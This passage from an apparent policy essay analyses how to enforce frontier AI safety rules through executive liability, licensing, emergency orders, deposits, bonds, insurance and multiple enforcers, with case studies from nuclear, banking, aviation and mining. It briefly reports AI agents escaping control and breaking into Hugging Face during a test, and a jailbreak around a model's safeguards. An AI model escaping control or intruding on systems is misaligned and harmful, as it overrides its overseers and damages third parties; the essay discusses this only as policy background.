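An individual version should require prosecutors to prove that the executive's precautions were inadequate, instead of copying the reversed burden of proof. Prosecutors could use the company's own safety framework as a guide to what was reasonable. Under a reversed burden, a company that cannot prove its precautions were adequate loses money and reputation, but an executive could spend years in prison because a former employer would not hand over the records. Britain abandoned a reversed burden for senior managers even though only fines and bans were at stake.

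If Congress created the penalties, a president could also pardon an executive more easily than a company, because the company may have paid its fine before a friendly president takes office, while the executive may still be appealing. A state legislature could avoid this by creating the offence itself, since presidents cannot pardon state crimes. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but it might well not displace a state crime of causing harm through inadequate precautions.

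### Fault, silence and resignations

Proving what an executive knew should become easier as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), argues that only the first company to lose control of an agent in this way could say it didn't know this was possible. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular test is unsafe. A court needs records to establish the latter, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns of "insurmountable accountability gaps" if developers do not document their work thoroughly.

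If a law punishes executives only for what they actually knew, they have a reason to avoid learning about problems. They may tell staff to raise concerns by telephone, or send every awkward question through a lawyer. Tsetis reports instead that personal liability makes leaders want to hear about problems early. Both effects are plausible, and which one occurs probably depends on how the offence is worded. Under the *Park* doctrine, for example, ignorance is no defence, so executives gain by finding out.

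Even a well-worded offence could discourage a company from telling the government about an accident, since an executive could go to prison because of the report. Legislators could make companies more willing to report by treating a prompt report as evidence of reasonable care and by barring its use against the employees who wrote it. SB 53 already protects certain employees from retaliation for raising concerns about catastrophic risks, but not from prosecution.

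Resignations are the drawback of personal liability that is hardest to estimate. Security chiefs have faced a similar risk since 2022, when a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a hack. The judge gave him probation. Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time. Although Sullivan's crime was the cover-up, many people in his profession worried that they would be blamed for their superiors' decisions. A head of AI safety who can write a warning but cannot stop a release has the same reason to worry. Safety staff would have much less reason to leave if the law made the executive who controls the release date and the safety budget liable, and kept *Park*'s defence for anyone who was powerless to prevent the violation.

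## Licensing: permission that must be earned in advance

Fines and prison sentences deter a developer only if officials act after it breaks a rule, and any of those officials may decide not to. Under a licensing system, the developer can't lawfully start until an official approves, so starting remains illegal if officials do nothing.

### What counts as a licence

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, granted by someone who can refuse. Several other rules look similar. Registration requires a company to identify itself, but the government can't turn it away. In an audit, an outsider checks the company's work, usually while the work continues. An emergency stop halts an activity that was lawful until the order arrived.

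| Tool | What the developer needs before it goes ahead | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Nothing | It keeps what it gained |
| Registration | A completed form and a fee | It goes ahead |
| Audit | Usually nothing | It goes ahead |
| Emergency stop | Nothing | It goes ahead |
| Licence | Approval | It waits |

A law can be worded like a licensing requirement but only require registration. Under the FRONTIER Act's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is registration because nothing in the bill would let an official reject an accurate statement.

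### How a licence changes the odds

The developer in the earlier example could gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and it broke even once its chance of forgiveness reached one in three. Now suppose the developer needs a licence, and officials send back an incomplete application after six months. If each week of delay costs $10 million, the developer loses $260 million. Applying before the tests are finished pays only if the chance of a lenient approval, g, is above about 57 percent, the point at which 200 × g equals 260 × (1 − g). This threshold rises with the cost of delay, and a developer in a close race might lose far more than $10 million a week.

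Someone still has to punish a developer that goes ahead without a licence, because the requirement doesn't physically stop it. But that case is much easier to prove than recklessness, because the prosecutor only has to show that the developer offered the model for sale without a licence. Insurers and business customers would also have reasons to avoid an unlicensed model. This help disappears when the developer uses the model internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence for public release would not have covered that test.

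The advantage also reverses once the developer has its licence, because revoking it requires an official to act. A licence that expires after a short time keeps the burden on the developer.

The main danger of licensing is that officials may approve applications from their friends and refuse those from their critics. They can misuse fines in the same way, but a company can usually stay in business while it contests a fine, whereas a refused applicant has to wait until its challenge is decided.

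### Nuclear plants

Since 1954, federal law has required a licence to operate a commercial nuclear reactor. The Zimmer plant in Ohio shows how powerful that requirement can be. In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the plant's lead owner $200,000 for poor quality control. The problems continued, and in 1982 the commission halted safety-related construction. The reactor was almost finished, but the owners had no realistic prospect of a licence, so they converted the plant to burn coal.

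Regulators found it harder to stop a plant that was already running. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs.

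Even so, the plant then stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The company's penalties and related payments came to about $33 million.

Nuclear licensing is also a warning that requiring permission in advance can hold back an industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although weak demand and overspending were also to blame. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

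### Bank charters

A bank needs a charter, which is a licence to operate. Before 1838, anyone opening a bank in New York generally needed the legislature to pass a special act. The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn describes how the party in power used charters to reward its supporters, until the state opened banking to anyone who met general conditions.

General conditions still leave regulators room for judgment. In January 2023, under President Biden, the Federal Reserve refused a payments account to Custodia, a cryptocurrency bank in Wyoming that had applied more than two years earlier. In December 2025, under President Trump, another federal regulator conditionally approved trust bank charters for five cryptocurrency businesses, including Ripple. A month later, a subsidiary of the Trump family's World Liberty Financial applied for the same kind of charter. The comparison is loose because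 the regulators were judging different kinds of application, but an applicant would reasonably conclude that its chances depended on the election.

Bank charters have the same weakness after approval as reactor licences. In 1987 examiners recommended that the government seize Lincoln Savings, a Californian savings bank. That spring five senators had met regulators on behalf of its owner, Charles Keating, who had raised about $1.3 million for them and their causes. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and the bank's failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion. The Senate Ethics Committee later reprimanded one of the five senators, Alan Cranston, and criticized the others less severely.

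### The 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing employees with this authority approved much of the company's work on the 737 MAX.

After the two crashes, an international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the plane's new flight-control software to judge it independently. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. But a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary considered the certification system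 effective overall and supported delegation, partly because the FAA could not hire enough specialists to do all the work itself.

These findings are compatible. Delegation may be unavoidable when the manufacturer knows most about its product, but the agency still has to understand the riskiest parts. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and by penalizing managers who interfere with them.

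The FAA still imposed a powerful sanction when it withdrew its approval. American airlines could not fly the MAX for 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, about 75 times the criminal penalty it later agreed to pay. But the FAA acted only after two crashes, and after China and the European Union had grounded the plane.

### Licensing the assessors

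The FRONTIER Act would license the organizations that assess AI developers, not the developers or their models. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which would report on the developer's safeguards at least every six months. Before licensing an IVO, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

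King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising so far. Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date, and IVOs would compete to find better methods. King also names two loopholes. A company that had spent more than $10 billion on AI but had little revenue would escape assessment, and officials could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it.

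Competition may also reward leniency. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, warns in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that under Illinois's audit law, auditors paid by AI companies will compete to cause them the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing of auditors could prevent this. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a strong incentive to be strict. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a suitable remedy. The bill would make IVOs almost immune from lawsuits, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

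An IVO could not refuse a developer permission to proceed. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. If it found a less urgent problem, the developer would have to say what it planned to do, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice. Bullock criticized an earlier draft for the same gap. The Under Secretary could try to close the gap, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

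Official inaction would also help the developer. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take a client. An administration that disliked the system could keep the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. Congress could prevent this by setting a fixed date after which no very large developer could release a model without an assessment.

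### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model through emergency orders, issued in two stages. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days unless renewed.

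These limits protect developers from an open-ended ban. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the final order was issued, so a hostile Secretary could stop a developer for weeks before a judge saw the evidence. A friendly Secretary could do nothing, or let an order expire.

The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

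Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. No other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department instead of earning a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

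Shakeel Hashim objected in the newsletter Transformer that evaluators could certify themselves and that dangerous models would become harder to block. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The court petition is better justified than the registration of evaluators. A president can't fire a federal judge, so a judge is well placed to reject a vindictive request against a critic of the government. Judges can also issue temporary orders within hours if the evidence is strong. But the draft does less to restrain the government's friends, because no judge can act on a petition that the department never files, and self-certified evaluators are less likely to supply the evidence for one.

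Senate negotiators were considering a proposal closer to the FRONTIER Act before their talks stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that under it the government could have blocked a release itself, leaving the company to challenge the decision in court.

### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic had recently received an order made without such a process. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told it to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, according to Just Security.

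The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, known flaws. The company added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

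The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had long not treated remote use of software as an export. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code.

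The evidence suggests, but doesn't establish, that the order was selective. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's own break with Anthropic. But DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch. This difference might reflect favouritism or just the timing.

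On 26 June, Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. A customer had sued only a week before the withdrawal. The government had taken a leading product off the market for more than two weeks and restored it before any court had decided whether the order was legal.

### The Pentagon's designation

The supply-chain designation is stronger evidence of punishment, because the dispute began with Anthropic's terms of use. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government refused any restrictions, citing national security. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, the department could have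 wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government went beyond cancelling its own contracts. It told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the evidence for these actions "slim". The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the court found a designation under one statute to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

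The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed a parallel designation under another statute and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have judges managing military purchases during a war. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's continuing influence over its models was itself a security risk.

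That argument has some force, since a military may reasonably avoid a supplier that could restrict its product in wartime, but it does not explain why contractors should avoid the supplier in their civilian work. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors that have shown no hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

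The two events show what a developer might expect if officials controlled its permission to operate, although neither involved a licence to develop AI or a reckless accident. Anthropic had publicly disagreed with the administration, and it lost access to customers twice in four months.

### Safeguards after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. Commerce's letter about Fable 5 set no standard that anyone could apply to a rival's model. Written reasons also help, because they commit officials to an explanation that a judge can compare with the evidence, as the California court did.

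Deadlines are harder to design because the law has to specify what happens when officials miss one. If the application is approved automatically, official inaction again favours the developer. If it is refused automatically, officials can block a critic by ignoring its application. A better rule would let the applicant go straight to a judge, who could order a decision within days.

Judicial review protects critics, but it can be slow. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to rule on the March designation, and a frontier model might be out of date by then. Review also does little about favours, because an applicant that receives an undeserved licence has no reason to sue. Congress would have to give someone else, such as a rival developer or a state, the right to sue.

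The traditional answer to favouritism was an independent commission whose members the president could dismiss only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that option on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and the other Democrat on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities. The court upheld the president's power to do this by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who answers to voters.

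An AI licensing commission would almost certainly fall under this ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's view that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". The FRONTIER Act never relied on removal protections, since it would give the main powers to the Commerce Secretary, whom a president can dismiss at will. But the ruling prevents Congress from improving the bill in the most obvious way, by giving those powers to commissioners who could be dismissed only for cause.

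The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, by a 5–4 vote, according to DLA Piper (2026). Congress could not easily use that protection for AI because, as Jones Day (2026) reports, the Court barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The justices left open how far Congress can protect judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, and lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head.

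Congress can still control how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes to grant a licence. The president's party could not alone approve an application from the president's friend. If the president fired the other two members, the commission could not license anyone, so the president would have to replace them before the friend could get a licence.

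This rule would not help a critic, because two members could block the critic's application, so the law would also need to let a judge order a licence for any applicant that met the published criteria. The rule would also slow decisions. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may keep an agency from acting quickly, or at all. If the commission stalled, every developer would have to wait, and Congress would soon face pressure to lower the number of votes required.

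## Money held in advance: escrow, bonds and insurance

A law can require a company to put up money before it starts work, so that nobody has to collect a fine afterwards. Coal companies, oil drillers and nuclear plants already operate under such rules. They can help when officials are likely to forgive a penalty or when the company could not afford to pay it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm has only $30,000 to lose, so the other $70,000 has no effect on their decisions.

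In Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × L. A risk-neutral company that must pay for every accident but owns only y will instead minimize x + p(x) × y. When y is much smaller than L, the company spends too little on care.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $200 million, so a company that cares only about money won't buy it. Raising the fine makes no difference, because the company would already lose everything it has if the accident happened.

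Shavell found that the problem is milder if a company is liable only for negligence. If a court would treat the lack of the safeguard as negligence, a developer that bought the safeguard would be free from liability altogether. It would spend $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $400 million.

Another approach is to charge companies amounts they can afford for near misses. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, suggests that courts award punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one was possible. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, the damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there were only ten, the limit would be ten times that loss. In either case, someone would still have to collect the damages. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, would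 make developers strictly liable for catastrophes but not require them to hold money or insurance to pay for one.

### Who holds the money

| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party, which returns the company's money when stated conditions are met | The company |
| Trust fund | A trustee, which owns the money and must use it for a stated purpose | The company, which has already paid in |
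| Surety bond | Nobody sets the full sum aside; a surety company promises to pay it | The company, which must repay the surety; the surety, if the company can't |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, which collects premiums from many customers | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |
| Self-bond | The company, which only promises to pay | The company; the public, if the company is bankrupt |

Escrow and trust funds stop a company from spending the money set aside or losing it to other creditors, but they can't make it pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. Surety bonds and insurance add a third party's money, so they better address this judgment-proof problem.

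A deposit, like a licence, is more credible than a fine because the company does not benefit when officials do nothing. The state does not have to collect anything, and the company gets its money back only if it shows that it complied.

In the earlier example, where breaking a rule earns $200 million, a $500 million penalty deters only if the chance of paying it is above 40 percent. The same threshold applies to the chance of losing a $500 million deposit, but a company that broke the rule can't recover its deposit just because an investigation is dropped. Somebody must falsely certify that the company complied, or change the rules. Mining and oil companies have also benefited from rules that, from the start, kept the deposit too small or did not require a real one.

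### Coal mines and oil wells

A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee the cost before they begin. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) found that state and federal regulators held about $10.2 billion in guarantees in 2017. Surety companies backed about $8 billion of this and self-bonds made up $1.2 billion, according to IEEFA's *Taxpayer exposure to U.S. coal reclamation costs run deep*.

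The self-bonds were the weak point. A regulator had to judge whether a company was financially sound enough to guarantee its own costs, and a company that stopped qualifying usually couldn't buy a replacement bond. Three of the largest coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. One of them, Alpha Natural Resources, had self-bonded $411 million of restoration work in Wyoming. The state let it keep mining in return for a priority claim of up to $61 million. The deal was defensible, because closing the mines might have left Wyoming with the whole bill, but it also shows how a government comes to forgive a company it depends on.

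Wyoming Public Media (2018) reports that taxpayers nearly had to pay for the clean-up after these bankruptcies. GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding, which it had found in no other energy or mining industry. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited any self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. That is a fair point, but narrowly avoiding a loss is a poor reason to keep self-bonding. Regulators do call in guarantees when necessary, and coal companies forfeited more than 450 of them between July 2007 and June 2016.

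Companies with oil and gas wells on federal land did post bonds, but the bonds were far too small. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the average bond was worth $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. Restoring a well site typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000, according to the campaign group WORC, so the average bond covered about a tenth of the cost at the low end. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Oil Well Bonds Won’t Cover Cleanup Costs, GAO Says* (2019) reports that about 84 percent of the bonds were probably too low. GAO also records that, in less than two years, the government identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because of inadequate bonds. A company that can avoid a $20,000 cleanup by forfeiting a $2,122 bond saves money by doing so.

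In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, raised the minimum oil and gas bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. Operators with existing statewide bonds had until June 2026 to comply, and the Bureau's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* gave them another year. The Bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed a return to the old minimums, which were $10,000 and $25,000 according to WORC's *Rural Westerners Condemn BLM's Rollback of 2024 Bonding Rates*. If the Bureau adopts the proposal before June 2027, many operators will never have had to meet the higher amounts.

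The Bureau argues that high minimums tie up capital that companies could use for drilling, and that its staff can still require larger bonds from risky operators during regular reviews. Case-by-case reviews could match the bond to the risk better than a single minimum. But they leave the amount to officials' discretion, which a deposit is supposed to avoid.

### Nuclear power

A reactor's owner has to provide for the cost of dismantling it, usually by paying into a trust fund that an outside trustee controls. The trust largely protects the money from the owner's other creditors, but the fund may be too small. In 2012 GAO compared the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formula for the minimum fund with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the formula's minimum was only 57 to 76 percent of the estimated cost.

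The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. An operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide what to do about any remaining harm.

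Claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the insurance. A disaster like Fukushima would exceed it. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of that disaster at about $190 billion, although this included work on the plant itself, which Price-Anderson doesn't cover.

Insurers collect premiums for the first layer in advance. The much larger second layer is only a promise to pay later, in effect a self-bond by the whole industry. The promise is fairly reliable because the owners of more than 90 reactors share it. Five or ten AI developers would make a weaker pool, particularly if one company's accident drove customers away from all of them.

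Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory AI insurance based on the nuclear industry's, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS points out that a reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Weil objects to the nuclear scheme's cap on liability, which he thinks makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. Once the harm passes the cap, an operator has no further financial reason to limit it, so the law itself creates a judgment-proof problem.

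### Will insurers cover AI?

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion in property damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. CSIS also reports that specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers have little data on past losses and can't easily see how their customers use AI.

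OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns to cover its own risks. Unless another insurer takes on part of the risk, a captive has the same weakness as a self-bond, because the money stays within the group.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a narrow legal requirement could create the missing market. Developers would have to insure against catastrophes and could not rely only on a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns. Ideally, they would use a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together, so each developer would have a reason to watch the others. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would presumably gain from such a rule.

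Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. CSIS summarizes their account of cyber insurance, in which insurers competed on price and did little to make customers improve their security. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, it may reduce care. For example, a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy no longer risks its own $200 million, so it has less reason to train its staff well.

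Insurers would lose money if they misjudged a developer, which AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents as an advantage over the FRONTIER Act's independent assessors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up money in exchange for high returns, and would lose some or all of that money if a defined disaster happened. Nobody would have to collect from the developer, but the risk would affect the developer only through the returns it had to offer.

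A presidential pardon cannot cancel an insurance premium, but liability insurance pays only after someone has suffered a loss and claimed for it. A deposit could punish a reckless test that did no damage, which liability insurance would not.

### An illustrative deposit for AI

The following design is an illustration with round numbers. It uses the developer's own money, held in trust.

| Feature | Illustrative rule |
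|---|---|
| Size | 5 percent of the developer's AI spending in the previous year, or $500 million for a company that spent $10 billion |
| Coverage | Every frontier model that the company trains, tests or releases over the next three years |
| Holder | An independent trustee that has no other business with the developer and does not answer to the government |
| Release | After three years, if an auditor finds that the developer followed its safety framework and reported its incidents |
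| Forfeiture | A court decides, using a scale from 5 percent for a late incident report to 100 percent for recklessness that causes serious harm |
| Recipients | First the people and companies that the breach harmed, then a victims' fund named in the law |

Basing the deposit on spending avoids a problem with revenue-based fines, which are small for companies that sell little. The FRONTIER Act's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, already defines AI-related development spending regardless of how a company keeps its accounts. But the definition includes security and evaluation costs, which a deposit law should leave out because a developer could otherwise reduce its deposit by spending less on safety.

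The trustee would choose the auditor at random from a pool of licensed firms and pay the firm out of the interest on the deposit. If the auditor found a breach, the trustee would have to ask a court to decide whether the developer should forfeit the deposit. If the auditor never reported, the money would stay in the trust until the developer persuaded a court to release it.

The developer would receive the rest of the interest. If the deposit earned 4 percent a year and the developer paid 10 percent for its capital, the deposit would cost the developer $30 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its AI spending.

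Suppose the developer could gain $200 million from a breach serious enough to forfeit all $500 million held. If the auditor had an 80 percent chance of finding the breach, and the court an 80 percent chance of then ordering forfeiture, the expected loss would be $320 million. A 20 percent chance that Congress would abolish the scheme and return the money before then would reduce the expected loss to $256 million, which would still deter the breach. But if the auditor caught only half of such breaches, with the same chance of abolition, the expected loss would fall to $160 million and the breach would be profitable. The auditor's ability to find breaches therefore matters at least as much as the political risk.

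A $500 million deposit would be meant to make recklessness expensive before a catastrophe happens, as Weil's punitive damages would, though it would not cover a $100 billion catastrophe. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences after the July 2026 intrusion, and that OpenAI had not agreed. If OpenAI had already paid a deposit, Hugging Face could have asked a court for a share of it.

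### Could a friendly government give it back?

A president could not remit a deposit created under state law, although Congress could preempt that law. A federal deposit would be more vulnerable to remission. Money in escrow arguably still belongs to the developer until a court orders otherwise, so the *Knote* exceptions might not protect it.

A trust should be safer than escrow because the trustee owns the money from the start and the developer has only a conditional right to a refund. The refund, like a bar from office, should depend on conduct rather than conviction, so that a pardon alone would not entitle the developer to the money. The legal argument is reasonable, but courts have not tested it on a scheme like this.

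A lenient settlement would be harder to arrange because the government would not be a party to the forfeiture case. The trustee would bring the case, and the victims' fund could sue if the trustee failed to act. The fund would give future victims a representative with an interest in upholding the penalty, which they usually lack. Because the fund would also have a motive to exaggerate breaches, any settlement should need a judge's approval, and the auditor should have no stake in the result.

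The developer could challenge this arrangement on several constitutional grounds. It might argue that a private trustee was using executive power that belongs to the president, an argument that *Trump v. Slaughter* may have strengthened. It could also say that the victims' fund had suffered no injury of its own and so had no right to sue in federal court. And the Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, so a court might refuse to take $500 million for a breach that did little harm.

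If a federal official licensed the auditors, as under the FRONTIER Act, a friendly administration might fill the pool with lenient ones, and choosing among them at random would not help. Letting states license some of the auditors would make the pool harder to control.

The design is weakest against a change in the law. An agency can easily propose lower amounts, as the oil and gas bonds show, so Congress should write the percentage into the statute. But a later Congress could reduce it, or order the trustee to return existing deposits. The victims' fund might argue that returning them took its property without compensation. That argument would be weak if no court had yet found a breach, because the fund might never have received the money anyway.

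### The cost to newcomers

Rich companies can afford deposits more easily than their smaller rivals. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements may wrongly keep out companies with few assets. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause a few million dollars of harm but has an expected harm of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who could comfortably pay $100,000.

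Small oil companies similarly complained that the higher 2024 bond amounts were a serious barrier and that the surety market had not solved the problem. The Bureau of Land Management acknowledged these concerns, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government.

A deposit based on spending would be smaller for smaller companies, but it would still cost newcomers a larger share of their AI spending. A start-up that spent $100 million on AI would deposit $5 million. If its capital cost 25 percent a year, the deposit would cost it about 1 percent of its AI spending, more than three times the larger developer's share. Letting start-ups use surety bonds would help those that could find a surety.

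Exempting small developers would be simpler but would leave out the companies least able to pay for an accident. A start-up with a dangerous model and few assets has little to lose from a lawsuit. If no surety will back it at any price, sureties may be too cautious about an unfamiliar business, or the start-up may be too risky to operate without a surety's backing.

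## Several enforcers: states, private plaintiffs, foreign regulators and later administrations

Under the deposit scheme, a trustee or a victims' fund could pursue a developer that the government wanted to forgive. A legislature can get a similar result without a deposit by letting more than one enforcer seek the same penalty.

### Two enforcers, one penalty

In the earlier example, a developer could gain $200 million by releasing a model early, and faced a 60 percent chance of a $500 million penalty. With a single enforcer that forgave the penalty half the time, the expected penalty was $150 million, so releasing early was profitable.

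Suppose two enforcers can each secure the same $500 million penalty, each forgives with probability 0.5, and the developer pays only once even if both act. If they decide independently, the chance that both forgive is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The expected penalty is then 0.6 × 0.75 × $500 million, or $225 million, and early release no longer pays. If they always forgive together, the expected penalty stays at $150 million.

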